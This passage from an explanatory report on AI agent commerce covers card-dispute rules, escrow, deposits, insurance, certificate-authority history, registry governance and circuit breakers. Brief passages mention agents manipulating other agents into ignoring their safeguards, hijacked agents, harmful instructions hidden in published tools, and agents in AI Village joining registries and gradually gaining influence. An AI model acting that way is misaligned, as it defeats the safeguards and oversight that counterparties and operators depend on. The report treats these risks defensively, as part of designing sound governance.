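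The system is expensive, and some cardholders abuse it by denying purchases they made. Visa (2026) blames fraudulent disputes and inefficient administration for billions of dollars in avoidable costs, though it made the claim while announcing six new dispute tools. It also has an optional programme, Compelling Evidence 3.0, that helps merchants answer false fraud claims by identifying when the cardholder took part in the purchase. When an AI agent makes the purchase, such evidence might show only that the cardholder delegated the task, which both sides may already agree on.

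### What the 2026 card rules say about agents

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that the existing rules recognise two kinds of payment: those in which the cardholder takes part at the moment of purchase, and those in which the merchant charges a stored card under permission the cardholder gave earlier. If an agent buys from a new supplier that it found a week after receiving its instructions, the payment fits neither kind, because the cardholder is absent and has not given that supplier permission in advance.

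Authentication has the same problem. When a purchase comes from a data centre with no typing or screen movements, the issuer's software flags it as suspicious and requests a code that the agent can't receive. FBT Gibbons describes workarounds, including an exemption designed for corporate purchasing, but says that approval rates vary widely.

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates its framework to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rules now require identity checks for agent payments and a token issued for the purpose. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that rule 4.1.23.10 in the October edition makes the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, but sets no procedure for disputes over agents' purchases. Ordinary rules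 for online payments therefore apply, and the merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or used an authenticated token payment that moves fraud losses to the issuer.

American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Suppose the engineering firm's own agent misreads its instructions and orders the wrong servers, and the supplier ships them as ordered. Under Visa's rule, the firm would probably have to keep them or persuade the supplier to take them back. Under the American Express promise, the firm would get its $18,400 back, assuming the promise covers its card. Chargeflow found no statement of how American Express treats the merchant in such a case, so the supplier can't tell whether it would lose the money.

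Several other gaps remain:

- FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, so the treatment of a disputed Mastercard purchase has to be inferred from rules written for people.
- Chargeflow found no network rule that makes the company providing the agent liable.
- As of November 2026, Chargeflow knew of no law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain that is specifically about agents' purchases.

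Chargeflow sells chargeback services, so it benefits if merchants worry about these gaps. Visa also leaves proprietary material and some security details out of its public rulebook, so relevant rules may exist that outsiders can't see.

Better evidence would help resolve disputes even without new rules. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* observes that a chargeback depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment, whereas disputes about agents will often be over how the agent interpreted its instructions. Visa's rules require payment instructions defined by the cardholder and order confirmations kept for 120 days, but these records don't show why the agent chose one product over another. To prove that, a buyer has to keep the agent's log.

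In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a consumer's agent buys the wrong water filter at twice the price, FBT Gibbons thinks the payment may still count as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access. Regulation E doesn't cover the engineering firm, which isn't a consumer, so the firm depends on the card network's rules and its contracts.

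### Escrow, smart contracts and deposits

A commitment device makes a promise enforceable before the deal begins, whereas a chargeback recovers money after a dispute. Escrow is a commitment device. For example, a buyer of servers pays $18,400 to a third party, which releases the money to the supplier once the buyer has received and checked the servers. This prevents either side from keeping both the money and the goods.

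The buyer in the disputed purchase noticed the missing memory 45 days after ordering, so if escrow had released the money 14 days after delivery, it might have paid the supplier before anyone checked. Checking the memory when the servers arrive would prevent this and takes a few minutes. At 10% annual interest, waiting 14 days for $18,400 costs the supplier about $71. The buyer could also reject good servers to get a discount, so escrow needs someone who can decide disputes.

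A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, can hold the money and release it automatically. Chan and colleagues note that another agent can inspect the terms before relying on them. But the program needs a reliable digital source for anything that happens off the blockchain. A courier's signed record can show that a box arrived, but not how much memory the machines inside have. The contract also enforces mistakes automatically, so an agent that misunderstands its principal could lock money into a deal its principal did not want.

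Commitments can also help firms that need to act together, such as the 1,000 deployers who could share the cost of a $20,000 improvement to their model. In an assurance contract, each deployer pledges $20 and pays only if the pledges reach $20,000, so none risks paying for an improvement that too few others fund.

Forfeitable deposits work by making cheating unprofitable. Suppose a supplier can gain $10,000 by fitting its servers with used parts, and buyers catch it half the time. If it loses a deposit of D dollars when caught, its average gain from cheating is

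10,000 − 0.5D.

This falls to zero when D is $20,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.5), so the deposit must be at least that large to deter the supplier.

The calculation assumes that the supplier cares only about its average profit, cheats once, keeps the $10,000 even if caught and has no future business to lose. If a caught supplier must also repay the $10,000, a deposit of $10,000 is enough. If it can cheat five buyers before any of them complains, it gains $50,000 and there is a 97% chance that at least one catches it, so the deposit would have to be about $51,600. If the supplier could also lose future orders, a smaller deposit is enough.

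The calculation also assumes that arbitrators never punish the innocent. If they wrongly take the $20,000 deposit after one honest order in 1,000, the supplier loses an average of $20 an order. The agreement should also specify who receives forfeited deposits. An operator that keeps them has a reason to find sellers guilty, and a buyer who gets the full amount has a reason to lie. Compensating the buyer only for proven losses and putting the rest into a fund for other victims would weaken both incentives.

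A small supplier may be unable to afford the deposit even if it would never cheat. At 10% interest, tying up $20,000 costs $2,000 a year. That is $2 an order for a supplier with 1,000 orders, but it is the entire profit of a supplier that makes $200 on each of ten orders. The marketplace can reduce the burden by accepting a bank guarantee or basing the deposit on the value of open orders. It can also inspect more deliveries. Raising the chance of catching a cheating supplier from 50% to 80% reduces the necessary deposit from $20,000 to $12,500. A supplier that ships nothing will almost certainly be caught, and escrow prevents it from gaining anything.

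### What a reversal can't undo

Chan and colleagues use the term rollback for undoing or voiding an agent's action. They suggest that two parties could agree before trading to reverse the deal if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into ignoring its safeguards. How far a reversal restores the parties' original positions depends on what has happened since the trade.

| What the agents have done | Possible remedy | What remains lost |
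|---|---|---|
| Placed an order that hasn't shipped | Cancel it | The supplier's time, and sales it turned away |
| Shipped the servers | Return them and refund the price | Freight, and a lower resale price |
| Revealed the buyer's spending limit | Ask the supplier to delete it | The supplier's staff or agent may already have used it |
| Paid in digital currency | Ask the recipient to send it back | Possibly the whole payment |

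The only reliable way to deal with data disclosure is to prevent it. Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent work with placeholders such as "customer name" while separate software inserts the real values, and only in fields that the recipient may see. An agent that was never given a spending limit can't reveal it, and the authorisation server can still enforce the limit.

The last row depends on the payment system an agent chooses. x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay a website instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 provides no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they usually do so only on a court order or government request. A marketplace that wants its dispute clause to have any effect should therefore specify how participants pay, or hold digital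 payments in escrow.

Chan and colleagues warn that developers and users may become less careful if someone else pays to undo their agents' mistakes. They suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay a premium or part of each loss, which makes the remedy a form of insurance.

### Insurance for agents' mistakes

Ordinary business insurance covers agents' mistakes unevenly. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they wouldn't normally pay for servers with too little memory. The vendor would claim on its professional liability policy, which covers losses that the vendor's faulty work causes customers. A firm whose agent was hijacked might claim on its cyber policy.

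Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of these policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. A firm can find out whether its use of AI is insured only by reading its own policy.

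AIUC and some other specialist insurers sell cover for part of what ordinary policies exclude. In 2025, for example, the startup Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers AI tools performing worse than expected. Armilla told the Financial Times that the policy might pay if, for instance, a chatbot's accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%. A sales agent that had always misquoted one offer in 50 would not have got worse, so a supplier with this kind of policy might recover nothing for the missing memory.

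Insurers could reward careful firms with lower premiums. In the earlier example, a $5,000 precaution reduced a deployer's yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 4% to 1%. If the insurer charges the expected loss plus 30%, the premium falls from $26,000 to $6,500, a saving of almost four times the cost of the precaution. But the insurer must be able to check that the deployer took the precaution and has kept it in place, which regular audits can show. If the insurer charges every firm the same, careful firms subsidise careless ones and may drop their cover.

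Nobody yet knows the real percentages. Reid and colleagues note that companies rarely publish their agents' failures and that public databases mostly contain the dramatic ones. An insurer could gradually build the record it needs by requiring its customers to report small failures too. Contracts add uncertainty, because the parties may argue over whether a cap on damages applies. Mayer Brown expects that a customer whose agent bought 1,000 chairs would accuse the provider of gross negligence to avoid the cap.

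The hardest risk to insure is one mistake that affects many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $5 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 0.2%, so premiums of $6.5 million and a modest reserve are enough. Now suppose all the deployers use the same model, and the losses come from a fault that affects all of them at once, in one year out of 100. The average is still $5 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $500 million, or about 77 years of premiums.

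An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for one provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses. An insurer can spread its customers across different models if it knows which model each one uses. It can also cap what it pays for a single event. But if one event cost 1,000 deployers $500,000 each, a $50 million cap would give each of them only $50,000, at a time when the firms they trade with were also short of money.

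### The server purchase under two rulebooks

Suppose the engineering firm can choose between two marketplaces. In the first, orders above $5,000 have a 24-hour cooling-off period, the seller is responsible for whatever its agent offers, and buyers have 90 days to complain. In the second, orders are final immediately, the buyer is responsible for whatever its agent accepts, and buyers have 30 days to complain. The firm could resell unwanted servers for $16,000, and adding the missing memory would cost $3,000. The vendor's contract limits its liability to $300.

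| Dispute | First rulebook | Second rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent spends $18,400 after the manager has cut its limit to $10,000 | The buyer cancels and pays $184 | The buyer resells the servers and loses $2,400 |
| The servers arrive with half the memory | The supplier pays $2,700 and the vendor $300 | The buyer pays $3,000 |

The model developer pays nothing in any of these cases. The buyer would prefer the first rulebook, but the supplier will probably raise its prices to cover much of its share of the losses. If one order in 50 has the memory problem, those losses average $60 an order, split between the supplier and its vendor. Under the second rulebook, buyers pay the same average amount themselves, in occasional bills of $3,000.

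The two rulebooks differ more in which mistakes they encourage firms to fix. The first puts pressure on suppliers, who may then demand a better sales agent. The second gives every buyer a reason to make its agent check the memory, which takes little effort. Neither puts much pressure on the vendor, which can correct the fault for all its customers but risks only $300. The marketplace could change that by admitting vendors as participants and making them liable to suppliers for their agents' misquotations, up to the value of the order.

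## Running and supervising the shared infrastructure

How well either rulebook works depends on the marketplace operator that applies it. The operator decides which suppliers to admit, holds the deposits, names the arbitrators and earns a commission on every sale. Companies that run agent registries, sign credentials or watch for fraud have similar power over firms that may never have heard of them. DTI argues that whoever does this technical work must first be trustworthy. DTI runs a registry itself, so it has an interest in who is judged trustworthy.

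Appointing someone to check the operator only shifts the problem to the checker, who also needs checking. In practice, the chain of checkers can end where outsiders can see an operator's mistakes and someone can remove the operator without seriously harming everyone who depends on it. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, took decades to reach something like this.

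### How one failure exposed every website

When a browser connects to a secure site, it has to know that the public key it receives belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates that link a site's name to its key. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities to accept, and few users look at the list.

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority on that list, also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that signed certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed one for Google's sites, which somebody used for weeks to intercept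 traffic to them. Requests to check that certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out more. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs. As a result, nobody could rely on even the genuine certificates from those servers. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, which put the company out of business and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, disrupted Dutch government services.

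An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, points to a deeper weakness: browsers accepted about 600 authorities, any of which could vouch for any website. Choosing a careful authority therefore gave a site little protection, because an attacker could use a less careful one.

Suppose each of 600 authorities has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach is 45% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰), and any breach endangers every site. If a site could name the only authority allowed to vouch for it, its risk would fall to 0.1%. Chrome already had such a restriction for Google's sites, so an Iranian user saw a warning and reported the false certificate. Designers of agent registries can include this limit from the start by letting an issuer sign only for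 organisations that have chosen it. Nguyen and Husain's test federation had a similar rule.

### Public logs and gradual removal

Google engineers responded to such attacks with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, which are Merkle trees, and receives signed promises to include it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these promises. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs make false certificates harder to hide, though they don't prevent them, and an authority can't remove the evidence by deleting records on its own servers.

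The logs also helped with a problem that ENISA raised in 2011, that some certificate authorities might be too large to fail. In 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. After further problems, the makers of Chrome and Firefox announced in 2017 that they would stop accepting Symantec's certificates in stages, over more than a year. Removing Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web, but the published timetable made removal possible by giving websites time to switch. Symantec sold its certificate business.

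If a fraudster obtained a credential for a sales agent in the hardware supplier's name, a log of agent credentials would let the supplier find it within a day or so, instead of hearing about it from a buyer who had already paid. But the log would also show competitors which firms had started using agents. One compromise is to log the long-lasting credentials of organisations and leave out the short-lived ones that agents receive for each task.

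### Free certificates and what they never promised

*Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate in 2015. A smaller authority gave some certificates away but charged for revoking them. When the Heartbleed flaw forced many websites to replace their keys in 2014, that fee discouraged them from revoking certificates that were no longer safe. An issuer of agent credentials should make revocation free even if it charges for everything else.

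By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued more than 538 million free, automated certificates on a budget of about $3 million a year. A few months later, it had 13 full-time staff. But it had also needed browsers to accept it as a new authority. Buying an established authority's place on their lists would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already accepted, agreed to vouch for it. Let's Encrypt's own root certificate wasn't accepted by all the major browsers and platforms until August 2018. A non-profit issuer of credentials for AI agents would probably need a similar sponsor.

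ISRG (2019), the non-profit that runs the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, reports that the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from 39% to more than 80% in four years. Browser makers contributed to the increase by marking or penalising unencrypted sites, so free certificates don't explain all of it.

A certificate of this kind shows only that its holder controls a web address. Sophos' *Let's Encrypt issues one billionth free certificate* mentions fake PayPal sites that obtained valid certificates because Let's Encrypt doesn't investigate what a site contains. Visitors' connections were properly encrypted, but thieves ran the sites. Some authorities sold stricter certificates after checking a company's registration, but users didn't notice the difference and browser makers largely stopped displaying it.

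Agents could make better use of such distinctions, since software can check the certificate type every time. The buyer could tell its purchasing agent to require a verified company registration for any order above $5,000. This would exclude some fraudsters, but a registered supplier can still send servers with half the memory ordered.

### Four ways to run a registry

A registry of agents could belong to a dominant platform, an industry consortium or a public body, or several authorities could run overlapping registries. The table gives rough judgements of how each arrangement would usually perform.

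| | Dominant platform | Industry consortium | Public body | Overlapping authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low if it earns money from those it lists | Limited, because members make rules for themselves | High from companies, lower from the government | Mixed, but each can expose another's mistakes |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Months or years | Often years | Fast for one authority, slow for a joint change |
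| Coverage | Its own customers | Firms that adopt its rules | Usually one country | Wide, with gaps between authorities |
| Cost to small entrants | Whatever the platform charges | Low to use the rules, high to influence them | Low if taxes pay for it | High if they must register several times |
| Likely route to capture | The owner favours its own products | The largest members dominate the work | Lobbying or political pressure | One authority becomes indispensable |

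A dominant platform can change rules faster than a consortium, as it did with certificate lifetimes. Certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules in a voluntary group, the CA/Browser Forum. In 2019, the browser makers supported a proposal to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate to about 13 months, but most authorities voted against it and it failed. A few months later, Apple announced that its browser would reject longer-lived certificates, and the authorities had to comply. Apple's decision was probably good for security, but a marketplace operator with the same power could impose a rule that favoured its own sales agent.

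Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that no single company should try to verify every transaction an AI agent makes. As the head of a consortium, he could be expected to take this view. He also notes that American card companies switched from magnetic stripes to chips years after the rest of the world, when fraud losses had passed $16 billion. He offers this as a reason to agree on standards early, but it also suggests that an industry can put off an expensive change for a long time.

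Public bodies are better suited to confirming that a person or company exists. Estonia already lets agents obtain official digital identities, according to DTI. But a public body would be a poor choice for updating message formats every month.

Dividing the work seems best for the server purchase. The state's company register can confirm the supplier's existence, a consortium can maintain the message formats, and competing marketplaces can handle admission and disputes. If one marketplace treats the supplier unfairly, the supplier can move to another without losing its legal identity or rewriting its software.

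### Ostrom's principles among fast and anonymous agents

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without exhausting them. She identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements had in common. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed 91 studies that tested the principles and found them well supported.

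Agents can exhaust shared services in much the same way. Suppose a supplier's stock system can answer 10,000 queries a minute and 5,000 purchasing agents use it. If each agent sends two queries a minute, the system can answer them all. An agent that sends ten a minute detects price cuts sooner, but if all 5,000 do this, four queries in five fail.

| Ostrom's principle | How it works among agents |
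|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Fails if nobody knows who is behind an agent |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Works, though operators must revise limits more often |
| Users take part in making the rules | Works for deployers; a vote for each agent would reward Sybil attacks |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Software can count queries, but someone independent must check the operator |
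| Penalties that increase with repeated breaches | Works only if offenders can't return under a new name |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Works for refunds, but is too slow to stop damage in progress |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Mostly works, but competition law limits what rival sellers may share |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Suits local limits combined with shared emergency rules |

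Ostrom's communities had between 50 and 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource and expected to remain neighbours. Operators of agent tools are far less settled. *Exposed by Design* (2026) surveyed publicly reachable servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared between two surveys about 72 hours apart. Some may only have been offline temporarily, but a week's suspension means little to an operator that will be gone within days. Of the servers tested directly, 91.8% had no OAuth login layer. A server that only publishes public information may not need one, but an operator can't set a limit for each user without some way to identify them.

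Anonymity therefore seems a bigger obstacle than the number of agents. An operator can enforce a limit on a million registered accounts but can't punish ten agents that keep changing their names. Because agents act so quickly, an operator may also have to restrict one before hearing its deployer's objections, whereas a village can warn someone before restricting their access to water. The principles are still a good guide to governing the organisations behind agents, provided those organisations can be identified.

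### Who was doing what in late 2026

Two of the main protocols now belong to foundations. Google gave Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to one another, to the non-profit Linux Foundation in June 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. No company can now withdraw either protocol or change its licence on its own. But companies that sell models and agents still pay for much of the work, and they have more staff to send to meetings than a hardware supplier does.

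| Organisation | Work | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force | OAuth 2.0, and the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates | Published standards, not written for agents |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Transaction Tokens, for passing authority along a chain | In development |
| World Wide Web Consortium | Formats for verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers | Published standards |
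| Linux Foundation and Agentic AI Foundation | A2A and MCP | Published specifications, maintained as open-source projects |
| Linux Foundation | Agent Name Service, a way to find and name agents | Announced |
| NIST | Tenets for agent identity | Published guidance; demonstrations planned |
| FIDO Alliance | Credentials that tie an agent to its user | Early work |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Focus group on trust and identity | Announced, with a first meeting planned for November |

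Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* reports that a focus group at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, will treat identity and trustworthiness as separate questions. The group plans to develop criteria for continually assessing whether an agent is still acting within its approved role. It reports to the ITU's security study group, which would need to do further work before the proposals could become an international standard. The focus group was due to meet in Paris, and again in Geneva in January 2027.

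Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on research priorities but did not write a standard. They want better ways to trace an agent's actions to its operator and to detect coordinated misuse by groups of agents. They also described good practice for companies that deploy agents, but considered methods for dealing with many interacting agents less mature than measures such as limiting one agent's permissions.

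These efforts let a buyer read a credential, but they don't provide an issuer that the buyer has good reason to trust. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise such an issuer, but found that none had taken on the task. Without one, the published formats might go unused.

### Watching a whole population of agents

Each firm sees only its own agents' dealings. If 300 purchasing agents suddenly cancel their orders, each supplier may see only one or two cancellations. A marketplace operator can see the pattern by pooling simple signals, such as orders and cancellations per minute, the size of price changes, failures of shared tools and new agent registrations. It can do most of this with totals, without reading agents' messages to each other.

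Operators could also map which agents influence which others and look for a few that have become unusually central. In OpenAI's July test, for example, such a map might have shown the agent that issued about a tenth of all assignments. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no operator mediates between the agents, so nobody can see enough of their interactions to make this map. Firms could voluntarily share partial data, but methods for combining it are at an early stage.

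Public data can supply some early warnings. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked public MCP servers for the UK AI Security Institute as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over a slightly longer period, tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. A regulator can use these figures to decide where to look next, but not to estimate how much money agents are moving, because a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool.

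Detecting a problem helps only if somebody can act on it in time. A circuit breaker is a rule that slows or stops activity when a signal passes a set limit. For example, a marketplace might stop all orders for ten minutes if cancellations reach five times their usual rate.

False alarms make such a rule expensive. Suppose the marketplace handles 100,000 orders a month and checks its signal every minute, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. It will stop trading by mistake about 1.4 times a day, for a total of 14 minutes, and delay about 1,000 orders a month. If one delayed buyer in 20 gives up and each lost sale would have earned $200, the false alarms cost sellers $10,000 a month. The breaker is still worthwhile if it saves $1.2 million in a crisis that happens every two years, an average of $50,000 a month. If the crisis happens only every 20 years, the average saving is $5,000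 a month, and sellers would do better without the breaker.

Requiring two signals to pass their limits at the same time reduces false alarms. If the signals are independent, a false stop would happen about once every two years instead of more than once a day. But if each signal detects 90% of real crises, the two together would detect only 81%. The signals are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a popular sale could raise both orders and cancellations. It may be better to let one signal slow trading and require both to stop it.

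### What stock markets learned about stopping trade

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then largely recovered. The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describe this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A large investor was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts through a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and led the first program to sell more.

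In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The first program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Purchasing agents could make a similar mistake if they treated a rush of orders as a sign of shortage and ordered early, adding to the rush.

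An automatic safeguard then paused the futures market for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon afterwards, which suggests that even a brief pause can help when software is trading, though it doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The cause of the crash is also disputed. A London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market, including on that day, by placing orders he meant to cancel.

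During the flash crash of May 2010, US stock exchanges had different rules for handling sharp price moves. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, orders could continue on other exchanges, which sometimes had hardly any buyers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. Regulators then introduced common price limits for individual shares, so that a pause on one exchange applies on all of them. They also revised the limits for the whole market. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 index can now stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020.

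Badly chosen limits can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed. In the United States, on 24 August 2015, the limits for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it harder to value funds that held many of those shares.

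Agent marketplaces could copy the short pauses and shared limits that stock exchanges use, but they have no equivalent of the regulators that can order all exchanges to stop. Reid and colleagues found no forum in which the operators of agent registries, marketplaces and identity services could agree on a joint halt, and it is unclear whether an operator that called a halt would be liable for the lost business. Until that changes, a marketplace can write the power to pause into its own agreement and exchange emergency contacts with the other services it relies on. It should also decide in advance what a pause doesn't stop, such as refunds and the delivery of servers that buyers have already paid for.

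### Too many registries and too few models

DTI lists six efforts to identify agents or help others find them, including a government scheme, a non-profit registry, a Google-led discovery service and blockchain-based projects. Some do not separate finding an agent from establishing who it is. A supplier that had to join six registries at $300 a year each would pay $1,800 a year, its entire profit on nine orders that earn $200 each.

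Connecting the registries saves money but creates new security gaps. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that connects MCP and A2A must reconcile two trust models, and that attackers could exploit the differences. Revocations can also arrive late. A registry that copies another's list of revoked credentials once a day may continue to show a supplier's revoked credential as valid for up to 24 hours. Registries that recognise each other's credentials should therefore agree on how quickly to pass on revocations.

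One problem with the market for models is that many agents depend on a few developers. Suppose 60% of a marketplace's agents run on one developer's models, 30% on another's and 10% on a third's. The chance that two agents picked at random share a developer is 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If ten developers had equal shares, it would be 10%. Competition authorities use the same calculation to measure how concentrated a market is, and a marketplace operator could publish the result if agents had to declare their models.

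Gradual updates can limit the damage from a faulty model. If the marketplace handles 3,300 orders a day and 60% depend on agents that use the largest developer's model, an update that spoils one order in 20 would ruin about 100 orders in a day. If the developer first released the update to 5% of those agents, it would ruin about five. The marketplace can't force a developer to do this, but the deployers can choose to update on different days.

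The largest developers also help to govern the protocols that agents use to reach their tools. This helps because they understand the technology and have reasons to keep it working. But a developer could support a technical choice that makes its own models easier to use than a rival's, and small firms might not notice until they had built their systems around it. Open meetings and published votes would make such choices easier to spot, as would a rule that no change takes effect until two independent teams have shown they can implement it.

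### Tools and registries that agents help to write

Stein studied 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers and found signs that AI had helped create 28% of the servers. Among new servers, that share rose from 6% to 62%. Anthropic's Claude was the assistant for 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

These figures include any server with some sign of AI assistance, even if a person wrote nearly all of it. Stein looked for labels in each project's history, such as a coding agent named as co-author or a configuration file for such an agent, and counted a server as AI-assisted if it had at least one. This misses servers whose developers used AI but left no label, so the true share is probably higher. A change in labelling habits could also account for part of the increase.

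AI assistance lets people publish tools faster than others can examine them, though it doesn't in itself make a tool unsafe. If a model tends to make a particular security mistake, that mistake may appear in hundreds of unrelated servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) could assemble only 24 validated vulnerabilities by February 2026. With more than 19,000 servers in use, the low count is more likely due to a lack of scrutiny than to the servers being safe.

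Agents have also begun to build places to meet. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built on leading models share an environment. When the organisers asked these agents to contact outside agents, they set up a public page with files that other agents could read. They revised the page's conventions after misunderstandings and added themselves to agent registries. This is a small case from a project designed to see what agents would do, and Reid and colleagues have not seen agents take over infrastructure on a large scale.

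Agents that already have influence may gradually gain more of it. If a registry lists the most-used tools first and agents choose from the top of the list, an early leader may stay there even after a better tool appears. If agents also write the reviews and the tools, it may be hard to identify anyone who decided on this outcome. An operator can reserve some of the top places for newer tools that have passed a review, reset old usage counts and require a named person or company to take responsibility for each listing.

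The operator can also require publishers to sign each release, so that an agent can check where a tool came from before using it. A signature wouldn't reveal a harmful instruction that the publisher put in the tool, so someone still has to review it. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools in Stein's data grew by about 13,000 a month. Spending 15 minutes on each new tool would have taken about 21 full-time reviewers, not many more people than Let's Encrypt employed in 2019. But 15 minutes is too short to find a well-hidden flaw, and every update would need another review. Reviewers could spend more time on tools that move money and leave most of the others to automated checks.
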